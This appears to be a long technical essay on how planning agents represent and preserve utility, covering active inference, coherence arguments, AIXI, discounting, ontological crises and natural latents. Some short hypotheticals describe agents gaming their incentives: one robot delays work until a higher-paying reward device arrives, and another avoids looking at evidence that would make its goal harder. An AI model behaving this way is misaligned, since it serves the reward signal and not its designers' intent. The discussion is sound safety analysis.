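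Planning inference approaches expected reward as λ goes to zero, because λ multiplies the reward inside an exponential that gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, and shrinking λ removes that excess weight. Active inference approaches expected reward as β goes to infinity, because β multiplies the expected reward itself, and a large β makes the value of information negligible by comparison.

As β grows, C puts nearly all its probability on the best possible payment. Da Costa and colleagues' formula still ranks the plans by average reward for any large β, so it selects the safe action in the example. However, they describe the agent as choosing the plan most likely to reach the states with the highest reward. That would be the gamble, which has a 0.1 chance of paying 5 when the safe action has none.

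Even under these conditions, the standard version of active inference is only guaranteed to maximise reward one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions and chooses a first action by adding up exp(−G) over all the sequences that start with it. When β is very large, the best sequence dominates the sum. Like marginal MAP, this agent would choose B in the lamp task because no fixed sequence that starts with A succeeds more than half the time. A newer version, sophisticated inference, calculates expected free energy recursively and assumes that the agent will choose its best action after each new observation. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite horizon. They add that the published algorithm doesn't generally make exact inferences, so its performance depends on how good its approximations are.

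### Two corrections and a test

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) try to unite active inference and planning as inference. They add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make informative plans more probable. Minimising ordinary variational free energy then also minimises expected free energy plus a complexity term, so perception, learning and planning become one kind of calculation.

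Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that this isn't yet planning, because the agent's beliefs can still settle on lucky events that its policy can't bring about. They add the correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use to turn marginal inference into planning inference, and say that this correction alone gives an agent that maximises expected reward. That is true if the dynamics are deterministic or held fixed, but otherwise the correction leaves the gamble's score at 2.76.

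They tested the combination in three grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes and can switch to a scanning mode that makes its sensors nearly exact. In RockSample, it can check whether each of three rocks is good, sample a rock for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers that it can detect only from nearby. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

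| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With the planning and epistemic corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The epistemic corrections account for most of the improvement. In RockSample, the agent went straight to the exit under every method without a novelty term, because sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average and checking one seemed to have no value.

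These results don't show that an agent needs to value information for its own sake if it has enough computing time to simulate how its beliefs would change. Nuijten and colleagues make their comparison with a limited kind of planner. They keep the agent's beliefs about the rocks fixed while it plans, so in a simulated future a check can't change what the agent does next. MC-AIXI-CTW, whose only utility was reward, updated its model during every simulation and learned when to listen for the tiger. The epistemic terms therefore seem to be a useful substitute for simulating changes of belief, which can take a lot of computation in larger problems.

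## The view that utility is only a description of behaviour

The planners discussed so far all calculate a score from rewards, histories, programs or preferred observations. But an observer can also write down a utility function for a system that calculates no score. On this view, a utility function summarises what a system does, and nothing inside the system has to correspond to it.

Suppose two programs each pull the left lever of a box a hundred times. The first contains a single instruction, "pull left". The second predicts the payment from each lever and pulls left because it has the higher average. "It maximises its payments" fits the behaviour of both programs equally well. But only the second program calculates payments, and it would switch to the right lever if a programmer reversed their sign in the calculation.

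### A function that every policy maximises

Dewey noted that any agent maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the histories in which it acts as it would have acted anyway, and 0 to all others. This trivial construction works for every deterministic policy, however arbitrary.

The utility function has to depend on the whole history. Suppose it gave one point for each step on which the agent follows the policy, and the policy's first action ends a run that could have lasted ten steps. Following the policy would then earn one point, while disobeying once and obeying for the next nine steps would earn nine. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

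Random policies require a different utility function, such as one that gives every history the same utility. Every policy maximises that function, including the random ones. No utility function makes a random policy the only one that maximises expected utility, because a random policy's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the policies it mixes.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also explains that some such function fits any history of behaviour. But the function can't be used to predict anything, because to find out which action it ranks highest in a new situation, one must already know what the system would do there.

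The claim that an agent maximises utility rules out some behaviour if utility may depend only on the state of the world. Suppose an agent keeps walking from room A to B to C and back to A, and pays a cent at each door. If its utility depends only on which room it is in and how much money it has, and it values money, no utility function makes this the best policy, because the agent could stay in the best room and keep its money. A utility function that depends on the history could assign the highest utility to walking in circles. The restriction no longer rules this out if the state includes a log of the agent's actions, because utility can then depend on the history through the log. The restriction also excludes reasonable goals, such as pulling two different levers of a box that keeps no record of earlier pulls.

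Another option is to allow any utility function but prefer short ones. "Win at chess" is much shorter than a list of every move a strong program would make, whereas the function in the trivial construction is at least as long as the policy it copies.

### What coherence arguments show

According to coherence arguments, a capable agent must maximise expected utility because otherwise it will lose something it values. The usual example is a money pump. An agent owns a red pen and would pay a cent to swap red for blue, blue for green, or green for red. After three trades it has the red pen again but three cents less. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extends the idea of consistent preferences to gambles. Some writers on AI risk argue that a system far more intelligent than people would have removed every such flaw we could notice, so we should expect it to maximise expected utility and pursue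 its goal to dangerous lengths.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that we could model such a system as an expected-utility maximiser but denies that it must therefore have goals in the ordinary sense. One of his counterexamples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function by the trivial construction, and nobody can money-pump it because it doesn't trade. He adds that in a deterministic world the theorem requires little more than preferences that don't form a cycle, which is a weak basis for predicting catastrophe. He does think people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but for reasons other than the theorem.

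*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Such a force is easy to see in an agent that already cares about outcomes. If the pen trader also wants money, its losses give it a reason to drop one of its three preferences, and it then acts more consistently. The twitching robot has no such reason to change. Training can supply the concern for outcomes, because it selects against programs that get worse results by going round in circles. This does not contradict Shah's claim, because the extra premise, that the program cares about outcomes, comes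 from how people train it.

Millidge raises a different objection, that coherence takes computation. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are about a billion possible situations, and an agent would need consistent preferences over all of them and over gambles between them. He argues that this becomes intractable in a complicated world. An adversary would have similar trouble finding a profitable series of trades, and the agent can easily defend itself by no longer dealing with anyone who keeps winning.

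The defence works against a swindler, but an agent can lose without one. A delivery robot that prefers depot B to A, C to B, and A to C will waste fuel driving between them even if nobody profits. Still, if the detours cost only a few cents a year and finding the inconsistency would take hours of computing, it is better to leave it alone. We should therefore expect capable agents to be most coherent where mistakes are frequent or serious.

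### Whether AIXI has a utility function

For AIXI and Monte Carlo tree search, we can look at the calculation instead of inferring a utility from behaviour. Looking and inferring can give different results. An observer who sees an AIXI with a dogmatic prior pull the left lever forever might conclude that it likes that lever, although its equation contains only the sum of rewards. Similarly, the moves of a short AlphaZero search fit Grill and colleagues' expression, which includes a penalty, better than they fit the game score alone.

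Even people who know AIXI's equation disagree about whether it has a utility function. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Millidge's use of AIXI as the standard example of an agent with a fixed utility function. Byrnes thinks AIXI has a reward channel but no utility function, though he called the point a nitpick and said he might be confused. In his post, Millidge treats reward and utility as interchangeable in practice, arguing that a reward function can represent any preference ordering over states and vice versa.

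The disagreement seems to be mostly about what the utility function takes as input. If a utility function is anything that assigns a number to each complete outcome, AIXI has a fixed one, the sum of the rewards in a history. But Byrnes is right that AIXI has no built-in component that evaluates how good a state of the world is, and Millidge's argument depends on there being one.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that training a network with reward shapes its habits but won't make it value reward for its own sake. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing its task, such as eating pizza, over completing the task without reward. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed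 by reward become more likely.

AIXI would give up the pizza, since its score includes only rewards. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward in theory, but he considers it such a poor use of computing power that it doesn't show anyone has built an effective reward maximiser. He says a planner is optimising reward if most of its optimisation comes from an explicit search over rewards, but not if most comes from the learned evaluation of the positions where the search stops. He puts AlphaZero in the second group and points out that it still played extremely well without its tree search.

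By this test, UCT optimises reward when its rollouts reach the end of the game, because it chooses moves by search alone and scores each rollout by the game's actual result. AlphaZero is a harder case. As long as its value network is accurate, a search that maximises the network's estimates also optimises for the final result. Strong play without search shows that the networks learned much of what earlier searches found, but not that they optimise for something else. The reversed-rules case is better evidence for Turner, because the old estimates kept guiding the program's moves after the reward had changed.

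### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

If utility is a description, we can ask when it is a good one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A "device" description says directly how a system responds to its inputs, while an "agent" description says what the system is trying to achieve and assumes that it usually takes the best action. Each kind of description is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

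P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture gave to the observed actions.

A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent because the mechanical description "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees". AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer case, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers. Yet the network can play Go well without any search, so a system that is well described as an agent need not contain a search or a score.

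Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends on the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle has one goal, to reach a particular balloon. The table gives −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so lower is better, and a difference of 7 makes the description with the lower figure about 1,000 times as probable as the other.

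| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if goals can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

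A system can still be described as an agent when it takes a clumsy route, as the fourth row shows. But the description depends heavily on the observer's hypotheses. In the fifth row, the same path looks like a device's if the observer assumes that agents must keep one goal, and like an agent's if they can switch goals. Running in circles might also look purposeful if the list of possible goals included visiting each corner in turn. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the probability subjective.

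The trivial construction doesn't affect the experiment, because the only goals allowed are the four balloons. It becomes a problem again when Orseau and colleagues consider much larger sets of hypotheses. With a universal prior over programs, some device is itself a planning program, so describing a system as a device rather than an agent adds at most the length of that planner. Penalising devices for computing time weakens this equivalence, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because agents' planning isn't penalised and any device can be rewritten as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's utility function. That might correct this bias towards agents, but the choice of penalty then partly decides what counts as an agent.

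### Reading a world model off a policy

An observer can learn more from a policy if they can give the system different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at enough goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see every state and reach it from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state", or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

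An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001.

In this method, the observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.35. The observer tells the agent either to pull the left lever and then have the lamp light at most k times in 20 presses, or to pull the right lever and then have it light more than k times. At k = 6, the second option has a 58 per cent chance of success, so an optimal agent pulls right. At k = 7, the first option has a 60 per cent chance, so the agent pulls left. From this switch, the observer can infer that the lamp lights on about a third of presses.

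Agents that care only about the next step can act optimally without knowing the probabilities, so their behaviour doesn't reveal them. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every trained agent failed completely at some goals.

This is a stronger result than fitting beliefs and a utility function to behaviour because, as Richens and colleagues note, one could fit both to a policy that acts at random and needn't have learned anything. But their method takes the goal as given and recovers the model. Inferring a goal from a policy requires a model of the environment, and determining the reward fully usually also requires the best policy in several environments. They also don't claim that the agent uses its implicit model to plan.

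Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, so with a larger δ it could meet the requirement and reveal nothing. The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the whole state, but only because the goals refer to hidden states, which the agent may reach without knowing it. If the goals concerned only observations, the agent wouldn't need to know about the hidden states. The result might also fail if there were a penalty for taking too long, since the proof relies on an agent that wanders at random until it succeeds.

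UCT can meet these conditions if its user can enter any goal as the reward and it has an accurate simulator and enough simulations. Its choices would then reveal the simulator's probabilities, which the user could also look up directly. The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which trains for a single goal, or to AIXI, which scores histories in one fixed way and may face environments with traps it can't escape.

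## What changes when the model is revised

Most of these agents learn while they act, so their predictive models keep changing. Often a revision only shifts probability between hypotheses that the agent had from the start, and the utility function stays the same. But an agent may also replace the states it uses to describe the world, and a utility function defined over the old states may then no longer apply. Or training may overwrite a neural network that holds both the model and the value estimates, which may change the utility function without anyone deciding to change it.

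### Updating within a fixed set of hypotheses

In the original lever box, the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 under H1, which has probability 0.8, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 under H2, which has probability 0.2. Suppose the box also has a lamp that the agent can look at before it makes a single pull. The lamp is lit with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.4 under H2.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the lamp is lit, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for H1 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for H2. These sum to 0.72, so the new probability of H1 is 0.64/0.72, or about 0.889.

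| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of seeing this | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Probability of H1 afterwards | 0.889 | 0.571 |
| Expected payment from left | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Expected payment from right | 0.111 | 0.429 |

Looking changes the agent's expected payments, but a payment of 1 has the same utility as before. The agent preferred right by 0.20 to 0.16 before looking, and seeing that the lamp is lit reverses that preference.

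The agent hasn't abandoned its plan, because a plan can specify an action for each case. The plan "left if the lamp is lit, right if it is dark" is worth 0.72 × 0.178 + 0.28 × 0.429 = 0.248, compared with 0.20 for always pulling right, so the agent would give up as much as 0.048 to see the lamp before choosing. When the lamp is lit, the plan is to pull left, and left must still have the higher value after updating. In the original plan, the lit case contributes 0.128 to the total if the agent pulls left and 0.08 if it pulls right. Updating divides both numbers by 0.72, which doesn't change their order.

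An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and keeps its utility function has no reason to depart from its best plan, provided that the plan covers every possible percept and always runs to the same final step. This applies to AIXI with a fixed lifetime. AIXI recalculates everything after each percept, but unless several actions tie for best, it chooses the action its original plan specified for the percepts it has received.

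The agent also can't expect its estimates to move in a particular direction, because if it expected an estimate to rise, it should already have raised it. Weighted by how likely each is, the two later probabilities for H1 average 0.8 again, and the later estimates for the right lever average 0.20.

### Discounts that undo a plan

An agent can change its plans without any new evidence if it weighs the future differently as it gets older. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

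Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It divides a reward that is n days away by 1 + κn, where κ is a positive number. With κ = 1, a payment of 110 in 31 days is at first worth 3.44, and a payment of 100 in 30 days is worth 3.23. Thirty days later, the larger payment is worth 55 and the smaller one is worth 100. With a constant daily discount factor γ, the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ, up to a common factor, so the preference never reverses.

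Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which discounts are consistent. Write d(t, k) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. In every environment, the agent's best plan stays the same as k advances if and only if each k has a number α(k) such that

d(t, k) = α(k) · d(t, 1) for all t ≥ k

As the agent ages, it may multiply all the remaining weights by the same number, but it must keep their ratios fixed. The weights affect a choice between two rewards at different times only through their ratio, so if that ratio changed, the agent's preference between some pair of rewards would reverse.

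AIXI's fixed lifetime passes this test, since every step up to m always has the same weight. If the weight depends only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that passes. But the weight may also depend on the date. Suppose a reward at step t always has a weight of 1/t². At step 1, a reward ten steps away has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. At step 100, it has 83 per cent. The agent becomes more far-sighted with age but never changes its plans. Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, argue that discounts that change with age best describe many agents, particularly people.

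A horizon that moves with the agent fails the test, sometimes badly. Suppose an agent can stop once and collects t/(t + 1) if it stops at step t, but at each step it counts only the current reward and the next one. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and receives nothing. Unlike Wyeth and Hutter's waiting agent, which had no best plan to follow, this agent always has a best plan, which is to stop at the next step, but it drops that plan each time. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would stop at step 3.

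Many practical planners have a horizon of this kind, including game programs that search to a fixed depth and the approximation of AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare in games, presumably because few strategic games reward waiting in this way. They also prove that the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, is small if the weights it uses at different times are nearly consistent, so cutting off a geometric discount at a great enough depth causes little loss.

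An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for that. Suppose it now gives rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will give steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. At step 1 it can take a reward of 4, worth 8, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can collect either 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. By its present weights, these two continuations are worth 5 and 9 in total, including the reward at step 1. An agent that expects to keep its weights continues because it plans to get the 9. At step 2, its new weights make the immediate 3 worth 9 and the alternative worth 6, so it takes the 3 and ends up with a total worth 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the reward of 4 at step 1.

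Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, and look for a policy from which no player would gain by deviating. Under their assumptions, at least one such policy always exists, but there may be several. In the waiting problem, stopping at odd steps and stopping at even steps both qualify, and the agent would collect 1/2 under the first policy and 2/3 under the second.

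In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tried geometric, hyperbolic and power discounts in a Monte Carlo planner and reproduced several of the theoretical results. The planner already knew its environment, so new evidence could not explain a change of plan.

### When the states themselves are replaced

So far the agent has kept the same hypotheses and the same outcomes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of things and states its model uses to describe the world. The agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, whose basic vocabulary may not include atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological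 crisis because the agent can't plan towards its goal until it has translated the goal into the new model.

He translates states instead of goals. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ give, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by the probabilities from φ. For example, if a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state with utility 1 and a 0.3 probability of corresponding to one with utility 0, its utility is 0.7.

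To find φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. Both have finitely many hidden states. A table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. He also needs a function in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹, which may not be an exact inverse.

A good translation lets either model stand in for the other. One should be able to start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model would have predicted. The two models should also predict similar observations for corresponding states. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here D, and chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

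Σₓ D(T₁ˣ, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁, A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀, A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random guesses, improved them step by step, and kept the best of ten runs.

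| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is the intuitive answer. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would get a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5. The 0.5 seems a reasonable compromise for a cell the old model did not contain.

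De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also has a problem in principle, because he requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on how their states are labelled. In the old model of the box with a mouse inside and no display, the left lever leads to a state labelled "fed" and the right lever to one labelled "hungry". In the new model, it's the other way round. Without the labels, the two models are identical, so the best translation matches the state after pulling left in the old model with the state after pulling left in the new one. The agent would keep pulling left and score the hungry mouse as fed.

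A richer model, such as one in which a hungry mouse squeaks, would help because the squeak would distinguish the two states. But translation by structure preserves the role a state plays in the model, which may be the wrong thing to preserve if the designer cared about the mouse itself.

Mennen's version of AIXI never has this crisis because its utility function already covers every program, whatever that program's ontology. Moving from classical to quantum physics only shifts weight from some programs to others. De Blanc suggests a practical version in which the agent starts with a family of possible ontologies, and the designer's utility function is translated into all of them before the agent starts running. Someone still has to supply a correct translation, but the agent no longer has to find one while running.

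### Percepts can change too

De Blanc points out that an agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on percepts. AIXI can replace every belief about the world and still add up the same rewards. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

But percepts may not be a stable basis either. Millidge points out, in an essay for the AI company Conjecture, that a utility function written for one set of sensors breaks when the sensors change. De Blanc assumes that the sets of possible actions and observations are fixed, and leaves the problem of replaced sensors to others.

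The objection is strongest against a utility function defined on observations. If a robot scores camera images for tidiness, it can't apply its function to readings from a laser scanner. Changing the camera doesn't affect the utility of a robot that receives a separate reward, as long as the reward still arrives in the same form. But suppose technicians will replace the reward device next week with one that sends numbers ten times as large. A robot that expects this will put off any work it can, because the same work will then earn ten times the reward. AIXI's equation doesn't convert the two devices' numbers to a common scale.

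### A utility that the agent has to attach again

Hibbard's agent uses the single most probable model and defines its utility in terms of whatever in that model matches the designer's description. When another model becomes the most probable, the agent must find a match in the new model.

Even ordinary forecasts can jump when an agent plans with a single model. Suppose the lamp on the lever box comes on or stays dark independently at each look, and the agent sees it dark twice. The probability of H1 falls from 0.8 to 0.571 after the first look and to 0.308 after the second. If the agent plans only on the likeliest hypothesis, the reward it expects from the right lever rises from 0 after the first look to 1 after the second. If it averages over both hypotheses, the expected reward rises only from 0.43 to 0.69.

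In Hibbard's construction, such a jump can reach the utility function itself. Suppose a robot has to keep "the plant" healthy. In model A (probability 0.51), the green object on the windowsill is the plant. In model B (probability 0.49), it is plastic and the plant is on the balcony. The robot gives watering the object on the windowsill a utility of 1. If one more observation shifts the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51, that utility drops to 0, even for the days on which the robot has already watered it. For an agent that averages over both models, the expected utility falls only from 0.51 to 0.49. The jump may well lead to the correct model, but its size doesn't reflect the strength of the evidence.

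Hibbard expects such changes. He thinks people also attach their motives to parts of a learned model, such as the parts that represent their mothers, and that these attachments may shift as they keep learning. But it isn't obvious which model the robot should use to score a future in which its model has changed. If it uses its present model, it plans as if that model will never change. If it uses whichever model will be most probable by then, it may gain by collecting evidence for a model in which its goal is easy to achieve, for example by avoiding looking at the balcony.

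De Blanc's method could also carry the utility over from the old model. Because the object on the windowsill looks and behaves much the same in both models, the method would probably match it with itself, and the robot would keep watering a plastic plant. Rereading the designer's description gives the right answer here. But if the description fitted John Smith's medical record better than his body, keeping the old attachment might be safer. A designer therefore has to decide whether the robot should follow the original description or the earlier interpretation when they disagree.

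### Utilities of events

The researcher Abram Demski traces the ontological crisis to the unnecessary assumption that utility is a function of complete worlds. In the view he criticises, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, and a computable function assigns each world a number. If the agent cares about beauty, this function has to compute beauty from the arrangement of quarks, and it needs rewriting whenever the agent's theory of physics changes.

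Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, proposes to start with events instead, such as "the room is warm". He draws on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their axioms let an agent combine events with "and", "or" and "not", and give each event a probability and a utility. The agent needs no list of complete worlds, and any event may be open to further division. The utilities must fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

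U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

On this view, tables and temperatures have the same status as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from experience. De Blanc's heating agent can keep preferring a warm room while it works out how warmth relates to its new physics.

Suppose an agent gives "the room is tidy" a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.8. It then learns that a tidy room may have mould behind the wallpaper, and divides the event into "tidy without mould", with a probability of 0.4, and "tidy with mould", with a probability of 0.1. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.4 satisfy the formula, since (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.8. But so do 0.8 and 0.8, or 1 and 0. The old utility limits the new ones without determining how bad mould is. That seems logically right to me, but an agent deciding whether to strip the wallpaper needs specific values for the new utilities.

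A critical review published alongside the essay makes a similar complaint. The reviewer accepts that the ontology problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution in the essay. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem without giving up utility functions, though it has its own caveats.

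Demski's proposal also changes what the agent must compute. Suppose pressing a button at any time is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate this utility from an endless record of what happened, because it would have to read the whole record before concluding that nobody pressed the button. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that someone will press it. It might start with a probability of 1/4 for "never" and 3/4 · 2^(−t) for a press at step t. The expected utility is then 5 at the start, 2 after one step without a press and about −1.4 after two.

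The reviewer replies that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. If a randomly chosen program presses the button when it halts, no algorithm can calculate the probability of a press. Demski prefers a theory called logical induction, in which an agent may revise its estimates however it likes as long as nobody can exploit them too easily with bets. He concedes that where delay brings real benefits, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing it will press it.

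### Concepts that survive a change of model

De Blanc looks for a translation after the model has changed, while Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts guarantee in advance that a translation will exist. A latent is a variable in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Their theorem is about two agents with different models of the same environment, but it applies equally to one agent before and after a revision.

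Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, about which both models make the same predictions. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two well-separated portions of the gas have nothing else in common, and measuring either gives the temperature.

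If the old latent is natural and the new model's latents also explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, then the new latents determine the old one. Anything about the old latent that can be learned from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is something they have in common, so the new latents must capture it too. Conversely, such new latents are guaranteed to determine the old latent only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. The new model could use X₁ itself as its latent, which trivially explains what X₁ and X₂ have in common, so the guarantee requires X₁ to determine the old latent. The same argument applies to X₂.

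The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose an old model describes a coin only as "mostly heads" or "mostly tails", judged from 1,000 flips, while a new model gives it an exact bias, with every value equally likely beforehand. After another 1,000 flips, the average uncertainty in the old verdict is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, someone who knows the exact bias is then uncertain about the old verdict by at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A utility attached to "mostly heads" would therefore carry over to the new model with little loss.

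This is encouraging for the heating agent, because temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. If the classical model predicted two portions of the gas correctly and the quantum model explains how they are related, the quantum model must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if it has no variable with that name.

But many goals concern things that are not natural latents. The cupboard that nobody opens and the person who went missing ten years ago fail the redundancy condition, because at least one part of the observable world carries no information about them. Some sets of observations have no useful natural latent. The theorem also requires both models to predict the same observations, so it covers a new theory that keeps the old one's successes and explains them differently, but agents often revise a model because its predictions were wrong. Finally, the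 theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not supply it, so the agent still has to work out which part of the new model contains the temperature.

### Retraining a learned model

An ideal Bayesian agent keeps all its hypotheses and changes only their weights. Training a neural network overwrites the old model and removes the Bayesian guarantee that estimates don't drift in a predictable direction. For example, if a value network starts by valuing every position at 0 in a game with only positive rewards, its estimates will predictably rise.

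MuZero learns from stored games, so some of its training targets come from older versions of its own network. In the earlier example, an estimate of 5 for a later position led to a target of 4.95. If the improved network now estimates that position at 3, the target should be 3.33, and training on the stored 4.95 would reintroduce an error the network has already corrected.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyse deals with this by returning to stored games and searching the positions again with newer versions of the networks. It replaces the old search results and value estimates but keeps the real rewards. This supports calling the rewards MuZero's utility and the network's output an estimate, because the program can recalculate the estimate whenever the model improves but takes the rewards as given.

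Reanalysis can't update everything. The stored rewards still depend on the moves an older policy chose, and the program might now choose differently. If the rules of the game have changed, the stored rewards still reflect the old rules. If the designer changes the goal, recalculating the rewards requires recordings that contain what the new goal depends on.

A goal photograph is easier to update. If engineers retrain V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, the stored list of numbers for the goal image is meaningless in the new representation, but they can encode the photograph again. Distances from the goal may change, so the robot could prefer a different plan even though the photograph is the same.

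Millidge warned that bad experience can distort a learned utility function, and describes a common version of this problem in systems with learned reward models. An agent that starts out badly gets very little reward, learns that everything is bad, and stops trying actions that would have worked. An agent that has been doing well may learn that everything is good and become careless. Exploration helps, and so does a penalty for departing from an earlier policy without this fault.

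An active inference agent that learns its preferences can drift in the same way. Suppose it computes C, the distribution over preferred observations, from counts that start at 8 for a warm room and 2 for a cold one. C then gives a warm room a probability of 0.8. After 20 cold days, the counts are 8 and 22, so the agent prefers a cold room. It now predicts its surroundings better but no longer has a reason to turn on the heating.

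### Search trees in a changing world

In a tree search, stored values can become stale within a single game. After each real move, a program can throw away its tree or keep the branch that matches what happened. If the model and the utility haven't changed, the averages in that branch are as good as before.

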